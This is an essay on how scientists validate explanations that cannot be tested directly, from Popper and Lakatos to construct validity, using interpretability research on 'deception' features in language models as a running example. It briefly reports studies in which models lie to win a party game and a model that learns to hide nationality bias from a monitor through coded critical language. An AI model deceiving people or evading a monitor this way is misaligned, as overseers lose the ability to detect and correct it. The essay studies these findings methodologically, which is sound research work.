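# How explanations of complex systems are validated when they cannot be tested directly

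## Why some explanations cannot be tested directly

An explanation of a complex system names the parts, causes or quantities behind its behaviour. People usually test one by changing something, or waiting for something to happen, and seeing whether the result contradicts the explanation. This doesn't work when the system is out of reach, when the explanation is loose enough to fit any result, or when two rival explanations predict the same thing. Scientists then look for substitutes and often settle for validation, which means showing that an explanation or model is good enough for a stated purpose. Earth science, psychology, medicine and economics each do this in their own way. The problem has come up more recently in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and a case from that field shows most of the difficulties at once.

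### A feature labelled "deception"

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It contains small computing units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, which changes with the text. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that they take to represent something nameable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines features as directions in the space of a network's activations. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. The training doesn't label the entries, so a person, or commonly another language model, reads the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label.

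Suppose the label is "deception". What could show that it is wrong?

An obvious way to test a feature labelled as deception is to check whether it activates when the model deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote the transcript of a party game in which the language model is a hidden leader and the other players demand to know its side. An honest answer probably loses the game. All 38 models tested gave the false answer at least once. In Google's Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of these episodes, and only one, "secrecy in interactions", reliably activated. The researchers also tried steering a Llama model, which means turning features up or down by hand while the model runs. They steered more than a hundred deception-related features, and the model still claimed to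 be a Snail when its assigned role was Slugmaster. Steering a feature labelled for bananas did suppress talk of bananas, so the method could have some effect.

This failure seems to count against the labels, but the evidence is thin. Some models played only two rounds, none played more than thirty, and the team calls its findings preliminary. As the team notes, the labels may be wrong, or the dictionary may not contain the mechanism that produces the lie. Even a successful steering result would need careful interpretation, because steering hard along almost any direction may disturb a model's output. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by calculating an empirical p-value for each change in behaviour, which compares the effect of steering a deception feature with a distribution of comparison effects.

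### Claims that rule something out

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the basic requirement its modern name, falsifiability, in 1934. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Popper meant this as a point of logic. Newton's law of gravitation is falsifiable because the sentence "the brick fell upwards when released" contradicts it, even if no brick ever falls upwards. Falsification, which means showing that a law is false, is harder because it also requires checking for other causes, such as a hidden string. Popper's stock example of an unfalsifiable theory was the psychology of Alfred Adler, which seemed to him able to explain any behaviour because it excluded none.

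The claim "somewhere in this network there is a mechanism for deception" is weak because no single observation could contradict it. The claim "this feature is active when the model deceives and inactive otherwise" is much stronger. The label "deception" alone could mean either, so its author has to say which activity would contradict it before anyone can test it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this requirement part of the field's definition by defining mechanistic interpretability as producing causal and falsifiable explanations.

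Falsifiability is a yes-or-no property, and most evidence is a matter of degree. The likelihood ratio measures the degree. It is the probability of an observation if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | explanation true) / P(observation | explanation false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the explanation after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds unchanged, however well the observation fits the explanation.

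*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, a bias somebody may want to remove. If it responds to men, it merely expresses the gender of the person in the sentence. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

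Put some invented numbers on it. Say the neuron is active in 95 of 100 sentences about whatever it responds to, and in 5 of 100 other sentences. A researcher feeds in a sentence about a male doctor, and the neuron is active. That had a probability of 0.95 if the neuron responds to doctors and 0.95 if it responds to men, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. A thousand more sentences about male doctors leave it at 1. Now take one sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Activity has a probability of 0.95 on the "doctor" reading and 0.05 on the "man" reading, a ratio of 19, and someone who began with even odds should move to 19 to 1. (With more than two readings in play, the denominator becomes an average over all the ways in which the explanation could be false, and people rarely know how to weight those.)

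A researcher who reads the texts that most activate a feature and labels it "deception" has roughly the same problem as someone trying to tell from a thousand sentences about male doctors whether the common subject is men or doctors. Texts about deceit also contain words like "secret" and "betray" and a certain kind of plot, so the feature may be responding to those instead.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether supposed "reasoning" features respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it. Earlier studies had picked out these features because they were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so that difference is about equally good evidence for a feature that detects reasoning and one that detects the word "wait".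 The team took the hundred top-ranked features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became more active, counting increases as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. For 248 features that had not responded, a language model then wrote counterexamples, both passages without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that left it inactive. None of the 248 met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

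The criteria were strict, and Ma and colleagues say that reasoning may well be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues inside one. The result is therefore evidence only against labels that say a single feature represents reasoning and nothing else. Still, it shows that researchers can find such a label to be wrong once someone states what it excludes.

### Four obstacles

With other explanations it is harder to get that far, and for different reasons.

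Sometimes the experiment needed to test an explanation is impossible or unethical. Linguists could find out whether children must hear language early in life to master it by raising infants in silence, but nobody will do this. They rely instead on rare cases of neglect and on deaf children who met sign language late. The neglected children have usually suffered a great deal besides the lack of language.

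Other explanations concern events that happened only once. In *Models in the Geosciences*, Bokulich and Oreskes (2017) call modelling indispensable to the geosciences, whose subjects range from the early history of microbial life to the future of the entire Earth. Geologists can look in the rocks for many consequences of an explanation of why the dinosaurs died out, but they cannot compare our Earth with one that the asteroid missed.

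A third obstacle is logical, and it affects even experiments that anyone can perform. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis cannot be tested alone. Any prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions or measures, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of those calculations, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the oddity in 1915. Both attempts to save Newton's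 theory had the same logical form, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos later tried to explain what made one legitimate and the other an evasion.

A defender of the "deception" label can give up any of many auxiliary assumptions instead of the label. One is that a false answer in the party game is deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone can currently tell whether it is. They want to detect strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they separate it from behaviour that merely misleads. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical could give some evidence. Language models are harder to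 judge because they readily play roles, and a model that bluffs in a fictional scenario may simply be following instructions.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that was rewarded in training for marking down loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe those applicants in more critical language. The summaries alone do not show whether this was a plan to conceal information or a reflex with no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling such cases apart requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are difficult to make at best and may have no determinate answer for present models. So if a deception feature is inactive during the party game, its defender can reasonably reply that no real deception took place, and if it is active, a critic can reasonably say that it responds to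 stories about secrets.

The remaining obstacle to direct testing is a rival explanation that predicts the same data. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Copernicus had proposed that the Earth and the other planets all circle the Sun. The distances and relative motions within the solar system are the same in both schemes, so no record of the planets' positions in the sky, however long or exact, could favour one over the other.

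Something similar may happen inside neural networks. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations, to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time. The team then removed the direction a probe had used, searched again, and kept finding others, about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Anyone who had stopped after the first might have called it the deception direction. Given the accuracy figures, the directions could also be parts of one spread-out representation rather than rival explanations. Whether more evidence could single out one answer is the question of identifiability.

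### Untestable, untested and expensive

People say "untestable" of all sorts of claims that are nothing of the kind. Tycho and Copernicus did disagree about something observable. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the others over a year. Tycho looked for the shift and could not see it, because it is far too small for the naked eye, and Friedrich Bessel measured one only in 1838. For two and a half centuries a decisive observation was waiting for a telescope good enough to make it. (Astronomers had long since sided with Copernicus for other reasons.)

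A claim is untestable in principle only if it rules out no possible observation, or if a rival claim predicts exactly the same observations. Such cases are probably rarer than complaints about untestable claims suggest. Much more often, nobody has yet built the necessary instrument or thought of a suitable test, or the test costs more than anyone will pay. These problems call for different remedies. A test that is too expensive now may become cheaper, but more data of the same sort won't help test a claim that is compatible with any result.

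In interpretability, direct tests sometimes take little computing time. Ma and colleagues report that finding their candidates and inserting words took around one hour on a single graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and that the search for counterexamples took about two more. They ran that search on at most twenty features at a time, or about six minutes per feature. The dictionaries for their main Gemma models hold 16,384 features per layer, so at the same rate one layer would take about ten weeks on one processor. There would also be fees for the language model that writes the counterexamples. This is a nuisance for a student but not much of an obstacle for a company, though it could become one with the largest dictionaries, which have millions of entries.

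### Verification and validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify (show to be true) a numerical model of a natural system. One reason is that natural systems are never closed. A model of the groundwater under a valley needs a boundary, but water crosses it through rain, seepage and pumping. Another reason is that different models can fit the same measurements. Permeable rock that receives a lot of rainwater and less permeable rock that receives less can produce the same water level in a well.

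Suppose the model predicts that the water level in the wells will drop by one metre, and it does. Concluding that the model is true would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because some other model may have predicted the same drop. On this view, agreement between prediction and observation confirms a model only partially. One can judge a model only relative to others, and it is mainly useful as an aid to thinking.

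Oreskes and colleagues say that validation is also impossible. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists and other modellers considered validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated. Part of this disagreement is about what the term means. People who build simulations often use "verification" for checking that the program does what its designer intended, and "validation" for checking that the model is accurate enough for a particular job. In that sense, a hydrologist can validate a groundwater model for deciding where to put next year's wells by comparing its forecasts with measured water levels, without knowing whether the rock underground resembles the rock in the model.

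The 1994 argument allows this weaker sense but limits it, because under that argument a model's predictive value is always open to question. A good record in wet years may be little evidence of how the model will perform in a drought, so a hydrologist who wants to use it for a new purpose has to check it again.

### Access without tests

A neural network is easy to experiment on compared with a valley. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a brain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, noting that anyone with access can read and change a network's internal states. A researcher can run the same input twice and get the same activations, or switch off one neuron and leave everything else unchanged. Ethics committees do not object to these experiments. A randomly initialised network is a natural comparison because it has the same architecture but no training, so its connection strengths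 are still random and it has learned nothing that needs explaining.

Some explanations of AI models are hard to test directly because companies often don't let outsiders inspect their models' internals, and nobody retrains a very large model to see whether the same features appear. Geologists are seriously limited by similar problems, since they can't reach much of what they study and can't rerun its history. Both problems mostly disappear for an open model of moderate size, which researchers can inspect and retrain.

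Researchers explain such a network in several ways, each of which commits them to different claims. An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output, such as pixels for an image classifier, but does not show how the network used them. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it. A circuit is a small set of components and connections within the network that is thought to produce a given behaviour, so researchers who propose one can predict what should happen when that part is removed. Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely any of these explanations matches the computation the network performs.

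Despite this access, researchers do not routinely test their explanations. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying on intuition, which they said had in some cases produced illusory progress. Their examples were methods that highlight parts of the input and methods that interpret single neurons. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) still urged researchers to ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, which is the question behind what philosophers call a severe test. Barez and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often validate their methods by "intuitive plausibility", and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

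Carelessness may be part of the difficulty, but Duhem's problem and the problem of rival explanations would remain even with perfect access to the system. Lee and colleagues observe that interventions on a proposed feature often change several behaviours at once, that the same intervention works on one input and fails on a similar one, and that several distinct features can appear to drive the same behaviour. An experimenter who can change anything in the network still has to decide beforehand which results would count against the explanation, and researchers have not yet agreed on when a feature with a label like "deception" should be active.

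## The view that an explanation must risk being refuted

The strictest view of evidence is that a result supports an explanation only if the test could have refuted that explanation. Popper, the best-known defender of this view, said he reached it in Vienna in the winter of 1919–20.

### Einstein's risk and Adler's experience

In *Science*, a lecture from 1953, Popper (1962) recalled working with children in clinics that Alfred Adler had set up. Adler traced a great deal of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child who didn't seem to fit the theory, and Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases, and Popper replied that he supposed it was now a thousand and one.

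If Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of his theory, as he did this one, the cases showed only that he could interpret them that way. Popper gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save it. In Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the turning of a forbidden impulse to some admirable use. In Adler's terms, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Admirers thought the theories' great strength was that they could explain such different acts, but if a theory fits both acts equally well, the likelihood ratio for either is about 1.

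Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, so stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear slightly displaced. Astronomers can see such stars only during a total eclipse, so they photograph them then and compare their positions with photographs of the same stars taken at night in another season. Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 found the displacement. Popper was impressed that the theory would have been refuted if the stars had shown no displacement, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected.

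Popper admitted in a footnote that this was slightly too simple, because about half of the effect also follows from classical physics if light consists of particles. The astronomers therefore had to use their photographs to distinguish a shift of about 1.75 seconds of arc from one of about 0.87. One telescope gave a value near the lower figure, but they set its blurred plates aside because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the optics. A remeasurement in the 1970s supported their decision. Still, even in Popper's favourite example, the astronomers faced Duhem's problem of deciding whether to blame the theory or the telescope.

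Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory, and that people must agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. He asked what a patient could do or say that would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis, was wrong. He doubted that analysts had ever discussed this. He thought Marxism was different because some of Marx's predictions were testable. When these turned out to be false, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper thought a theory could always be rescued this way, but that the rescue lowered its scientific standing. He still thought untestable theories could have value. He believed that Freud and Adler had probably seen much that was important, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths.

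### When rescuing a theory is legitimate

Physicists also rescue their theories from contrary evidence. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that when Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. He added that if Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them give up the theory, some would have been as much at a loss as any Marxist.

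Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme over time instead of a single theory at one moment. A programme's members refuse to give up its hard core, such as Newton's laws. When a prediction fails, they instead adjust the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core. Lakatos accepted such adjustments as long as they lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, and he called a programme that meets this standard progressive. A programme degenerates when its members only patch it to accommodate facts that are already known.

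One of his examples was the comet that Edmond Halley, using Newton's theory, expected to return about 1758. It did, after both men had died. Lakatos said that Halley had calculated the return to the minute, but even Alexis Clairaut's refined calculation, published shortly before the comet reached its closest point to the Sun, missed the date by about a month. The prediction was still risky, because few people in 1705 would have named any date for a comet's return.

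By this standard, Le Verrier's Vulcan was as respectable a proposal as Neptune, because both predicted where astronomers would find something new. An astronomer would have been evading refutation by continuing to make excuses as searches for Vulcan failed. Similarly, someone who believes that a feature represents deception may reasonably say that lying in a party game isn't real deception, if they go on to predict that the feature will be active when the model misleads a user outside a game. If that prediction also fails and they add another exception, the programme is degenerating.

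### How severe a test is

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to put a number on the risk in an ordinary experiment, which neither Popper nor Lakatos did. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) defines the severity with which a claim has passed a test as the probability that the test would have found evidence against the claim if the claim were false. As a minimum requirement, Mayo (2024) holds that we have no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have exposed its flaws.

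A researcher could test the label "deception" in two ways, for which the pass rates here are invented. In the first test, the researcher reads the twenty texts that most activate the feature and accepts the label if most of them involve deceit. A feature that really responds to secrecy, or to words like "betray", would probably pass too, so a false label passes 90% of the time. In the second test, the researcher writes pairs of passages with nearly the same vocabulary, where only one passage in each pair involves deceit, and accepts the label if the feature responds differently to the two. A false label passes this test 5% of the time. A true label passes each test 95% of the time.

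The severity of a pass is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 in the first test and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 in the second. The likelihood ratios are 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and 0.95/0.05 = 19. A researcher who starts with even odds on the label should be about 51% confident after a pass in the first test and 95% confident after a pass in the second. It would take 55 independent passes of the first test to shift the odds as much as one pass of the second, and a true label would pass all 55 only about 6% of the time. Reading more top texts doesn't amount to running 55 independent tests, because every batch has the same flaw.

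Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes how severely a claim has been tested from how probable it is. If very few features in a dictionary are related to deception, the claim that a randomly chosen feature is unrelated to it is almost certainly true, even though nobody has tested it.

The two approaches also treat searching through many features differently. Suppose a researcher runs the strong test on twenty features, none of which represents deception. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the results are independent. If one does pass, the claim "we have found a deception feature" has passed with a severity of only 36%. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 819 would be expected to pass falsely. Mayo counts such dredging among the practices that often lead people to infer an effect that isn't there. A Bayesian can be just as cautious by giving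 each of the 16,384 features very low starting odds, but needs some basis for those odds.

*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that severity converges as the sample grows only if the cut-off depends on the sample size. Large theories are also hard to test severely as a whole. Einstein's theory predicts nearly the same planetary positions as Newton's, so Newton's theory would have passed most of its tests even though it is false, and few of those tests severely tested the whole theory. One reply is to claim less, for instance that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance to within a stated error. Similarly, the matched passages test whether the feature distinguishes deceit from similar text, but they are much weaker evidence that it is the model's representation of deception.

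### Saliency maps and single neurons

Psychologists had already taken up Popper's demand, partly through Paul Meehl, when Leavitt and Morcos first stated it in full for interpretability in 2020, though others had called for more rigour before them. Their paper opens with an example of how intuition fails when there are many dimensions. Most values on a bell curve lie near the middle, but in a bell-shaped distribution with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all values lie in a thin shell some distance from the middle. A network's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an intuitive picture of them may be badly wrong.

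Their first case study was attribution maps for images, also called saliency maps. Researchers can specify ways in which such a map can be wrong. The map should mark any part of an image that changes the network's answer when altered, and leave blank any part the network ignores. Two networks that give the same output for every input should also get the same map. Many methods failed these requirements, and some produced nearly the same map after researchers had randomised the network's weights. In one experiment, the maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers to questions about images, and in another they helped only weakly.

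The second case study was on single neurons. Researchers had found neurons that respond selectively, for instance to cat faces or to the sentiment of a text, and had taken them for building blocks of what the network does. If that is right, removing a selective neuron should noticeably harm the network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos report that Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. But Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing others.

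Removing a neuron from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons at all, because the rest of the network learned to work with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on selectivity. These networks worked about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and some worked better. The building-block view could have passed this test but failed it, at least for neurons selective for a class of images.

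They also graded four versions of one hypothesis by how testable each was. The "very weak" version is that selective neurons are the foundation of network function, which can't be tested because "foundation" is undefined. The "weak" version predicts that selective neurons exist. This could be false, but some would probably exist by chance, and finding them wouldn't show what they do. The "average" version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The "strong" version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing the single neurons. On this scale, most labels that researchers give a feature after reading the texts that activate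 it most are at best weak.

### Repairs and pass marks

Lee and colleagues give a practical reason for the same demand. An engineer who wants to stop a translation model from using masculine forms for doctors by default needs to know what to change. If an explanation attributes the error to a component, changing that component should correct the error. If the error remains, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. This works only if the component behaves the same way across inputs and the engineer knows in advance what would count as a successful repair.

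Lee and colleagues find some successes. In one medical system, the network first assesses features of a knee X-ray that doctors have named, then uses those assessments to grade arthritis. The grading improved considerably when experts corrected the intermediate assessments. They contrast this with a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified in text formatted as chat, which did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. They judge many current mechanistic explanations inadequate for debugging, but think the field's causal methods produce more testable claims than the heat maps did.

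McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, went further and set numerical pass marks before the analysis, much as psychologists do when they preregister a study. The system was a tiny network built like a language model, with about 104,000 weights (adjustable numbers), and trained to track nested brackets. The explanation had to match the network's output probabilities and its weights, each to within its own stated error. It also had to predict what would happen when McCann replaced or removed single components, with a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects in each case.

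The explanation met three of the four marks, but it could not have missed those three. McCann built it from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. McCann first planned to use a quick approximation for the two correlations, but its predictions were negatively correlated with the measurements in three of five trained copies of the network. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. McCann tells readers not to take those passes as evidence about the mechanism, and in Mayo's terms their severity is roughly zero. The explanation missed the mark for output probabilities, the only one it could miss, with an error 1.74 times the permitted amount.

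The same pass marks were more useful when McCann applied the explanation of one copy to the others. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure. McCann then proposed that the copies perform the same computation in coordinates rotated relative to one another, and found that undoing the rotation allowed a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy to work on another. Fixing a pass mark in advance stops a researcher from quietly lowering the standard, but it doesn't make the test hard, and in this case the explanation failed the hard tests.

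Researchers must still decide how much error refutes an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself and not the software around it, to refer to things that really exist in it, to trace causes step by step, and to be falsifiable. They discuss each of the first three conditions separately, but not the fourth. Their definition of faithfulness does provide a test, since the activations that an explanation implies should closely match the real ones at every layer. But they also hold that the right precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system should presumably require a closer match than someone who wants a rough idea of how to steer a chatbot.

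### Objections

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in the 1980s that Popper was wrong to call psychoanalysis untestable. Freud held that repressed homosexuality was a necessary cause of paranoia. If so, paranoia should become rarer where the taboo on homosexuality weakens and people have less reason to repress it, which researchers can check. Freud also claimed that an interpretation brings a lasting cure only if it matches something real in the patient, which would make cures evidence for the interpretations. Grünbaum rejected this claim because patients also recover without treatment or under rival therapies. Without it, he concluded, the clinical evidence for psychoanalysis fails, because patients may be producing what their analysts have suggested to them.

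Popper had also worried about suggestion. He quoted with surprise Freud's remark that the results would be no less reliable even if analysts had prompted most of the useful dreams. So he and Grünbaum agree that the clinical evidence is poor, but they disagree about why. Grünbaum seems right that some of Freud's claims rule something out, and Popper's statement that no conceivable behaviour could contradict the theory is too sweeping. This correction does not undermine the demand for severe tests. A patient who wants to please the analyst will probably accept an interpretation whether or not it is true, so the patient's agreement is a weak test even if the theory is falsifiable.

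In 1983, Larry Laudan argued more broadly that no criterion separates science from pseudoscience and that philosophers should stop looking for one. Falsifiability is a poor criterion because it would count people who say that the Earth is flat as scientific, even though their claim has been refuted. Laudan wanted people to ask instead how well the evidence supports a claim. He also suspected that the word "pseudoscience" mostly expresses disapproval. Lakatos's case gives that suspicion some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos, a former Stalinist, wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as pseudoscience.

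A defender of risky tests can accept nearly all of this. Severity is a property of a particular test of a particular claim, so it can be judged without deciding whether psychoanalysis or interpretability is a science. The flat-Earth claim, for example, has failed severe tests.

For working researchers, the most important objection is that the demand would prevent exploratory work. Someone training a sparse autoencoder on an unexamined model has no hypothesis to put at risk yet. Leavitt and Morcos reply that intuition is an essential starting point, and that a method can be useful if it suggests hypotheses that researchers then test in another way. Lakatos went further and wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently, because some need decades before they predict anything new. He also thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme as long as its record is public. Paul Feyerabend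 objected that a standard with no time limit can never require anyone to abandon a programme.

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by exploring one set of texts, writing down the claim and the result that would contradict it, and then testing the claim on texts they have not used. Ma and colleagues did something close to this when they searched for counterexamples to the "reasoning" labels.

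## The view that unobservable causes can be validated indirectly, as in psychology

Popper's demand is easiest to meet when a theory makes one precise prediction, such as a shift in the position of a star, but psychological theories rarely do. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence, so psychologists infer them from questionnaire answers or puzzle scores, and they call a quantity inferred this way a construct. They cannot check an anxiety test against a known amount of anxiety, the way a grocer can check scales with a one-kilogram weight.

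### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a way to check tests of constructs, which are traits that can't be observed directly. An employer who picks workers with a test involving wooden blocks can compare the scores with how well people later do the job, and needn't care what the test measures. This doesn't work for a construct, because the measure used for comparison may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychiatrist rating patients for "compulsive rigidity". One patient seems easy-going but leans over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which tips the psychiatrist towards "rigid". There is no obvious reason to judge a test by whether it agrees with such a rating.

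They argued instead that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relation.) X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with other signs of anxiety. In the example, they correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks impair a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation.

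None of these results is decisive, since friends may well call an ambitious student tense. Suppose each of four results is twice as probable if X measures anxiety as if it measures ambition (the numbers are invented). If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2⁴ = 16, which raises confidence that X measures anxiety from even odds to about 94%. Results from four similarly worded questionnaires would not be independent, and their combined ratio could be close to 2. Cronbach and Meehl therefore gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour.

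They had a good example. Psychologists had built one scale of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, from the answers of hospital patients with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone turned out to score higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. No simple description covers both groups, yet Cronbach and Meehl thought that any clinician who knew the scale would have predicted both results. (A prediction that someone would have made is weaker evidence than one that someone wrote down.)

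A measure can also become more trusted than the standard people first used to judge it. People first took thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and physicists worked out why mercury expands when heated. People now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch.

The network's weakness is Duhem's problem, that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. Freudians linked paranoia to repressed homosexuality, a claim Grünbaum later used to show that psychoanalysis was testable. Suppose paranoid patients show no more "homosexual signs" on the Rorschach inkblot test than other patients do. The signs may be invalid indicators, the theory may be false, or the study may be badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl let the investigator decide which to change, but required fresh data to test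 the altered version, normally before publication. They also held that nobody can maintain a claim about a construct when results are repeatedly negative. This is close to the condition Lakatos later put on repairing a theory.

### Several traits and several methods

Two tests may agree because they measure the same construct or because they work in the same way. Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that people who rated teachers gave similar marks for intelligence and quality of voice, with a correlation of 0.63. The raters were probably recording a general impression. Campbell and Fiske (1959) dealt with this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* by measuring several traits with each of several methods and comparing all the correlations.

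Here is a small matrix with invented numbers. Students fill in questionnaires about their own anxiety and ambition, and their friends rate them on both.

| Invented correlations | Anxiety, questionnaire | Ambition, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Ambition, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Ambition, questionnaire | 0.55 | (0.88) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
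| Ambition, friends | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.86) |

The numbers in brackets show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The questionnaire and the friends agree fairly well about anxiety (0.45) and ambition (0.40), which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. These correlations are well above the 0.15 and 0.12 between different traits measured by different methods, which is some evidence that anxiety and ambition are distinct. But the two questionnaires correlate 0.55, and the two sets of friends' ratings correlate 0.60, so scores depend more on who is answering than on which trait is being measured. A psychologist who used only questionnaires would conclude that anxious students tend to be ambitious, when most of that relation probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of relations under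 every method, but checking that takes at least three traits.

Most real measures failed the third requirement, that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings for different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78. The ratings correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16 with a word-association test of the same traits. Tests of "social intelligence" had a different problem. A subtest on recognising people's mental states correlated more strongly with an ordinary vocabulary test (0.47) than with two other subtests of social intelligence (0.23 and 0.31).

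Interpretability researchers could make the same table for "deception" and "secrecy", using probes as one method and sparse autoencoder features as another. If the deception probe correlated more strongly with the secrecy probe than with the deception feature, they would have little reason to believe either label.

### Whether the construct exists

A measure can have the expected correlations even when the construct it is supposed to measure has no effect on its scores. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability, vocabulary and school year, as scores on a reading test should. But shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, because reading ability has no effect on it.

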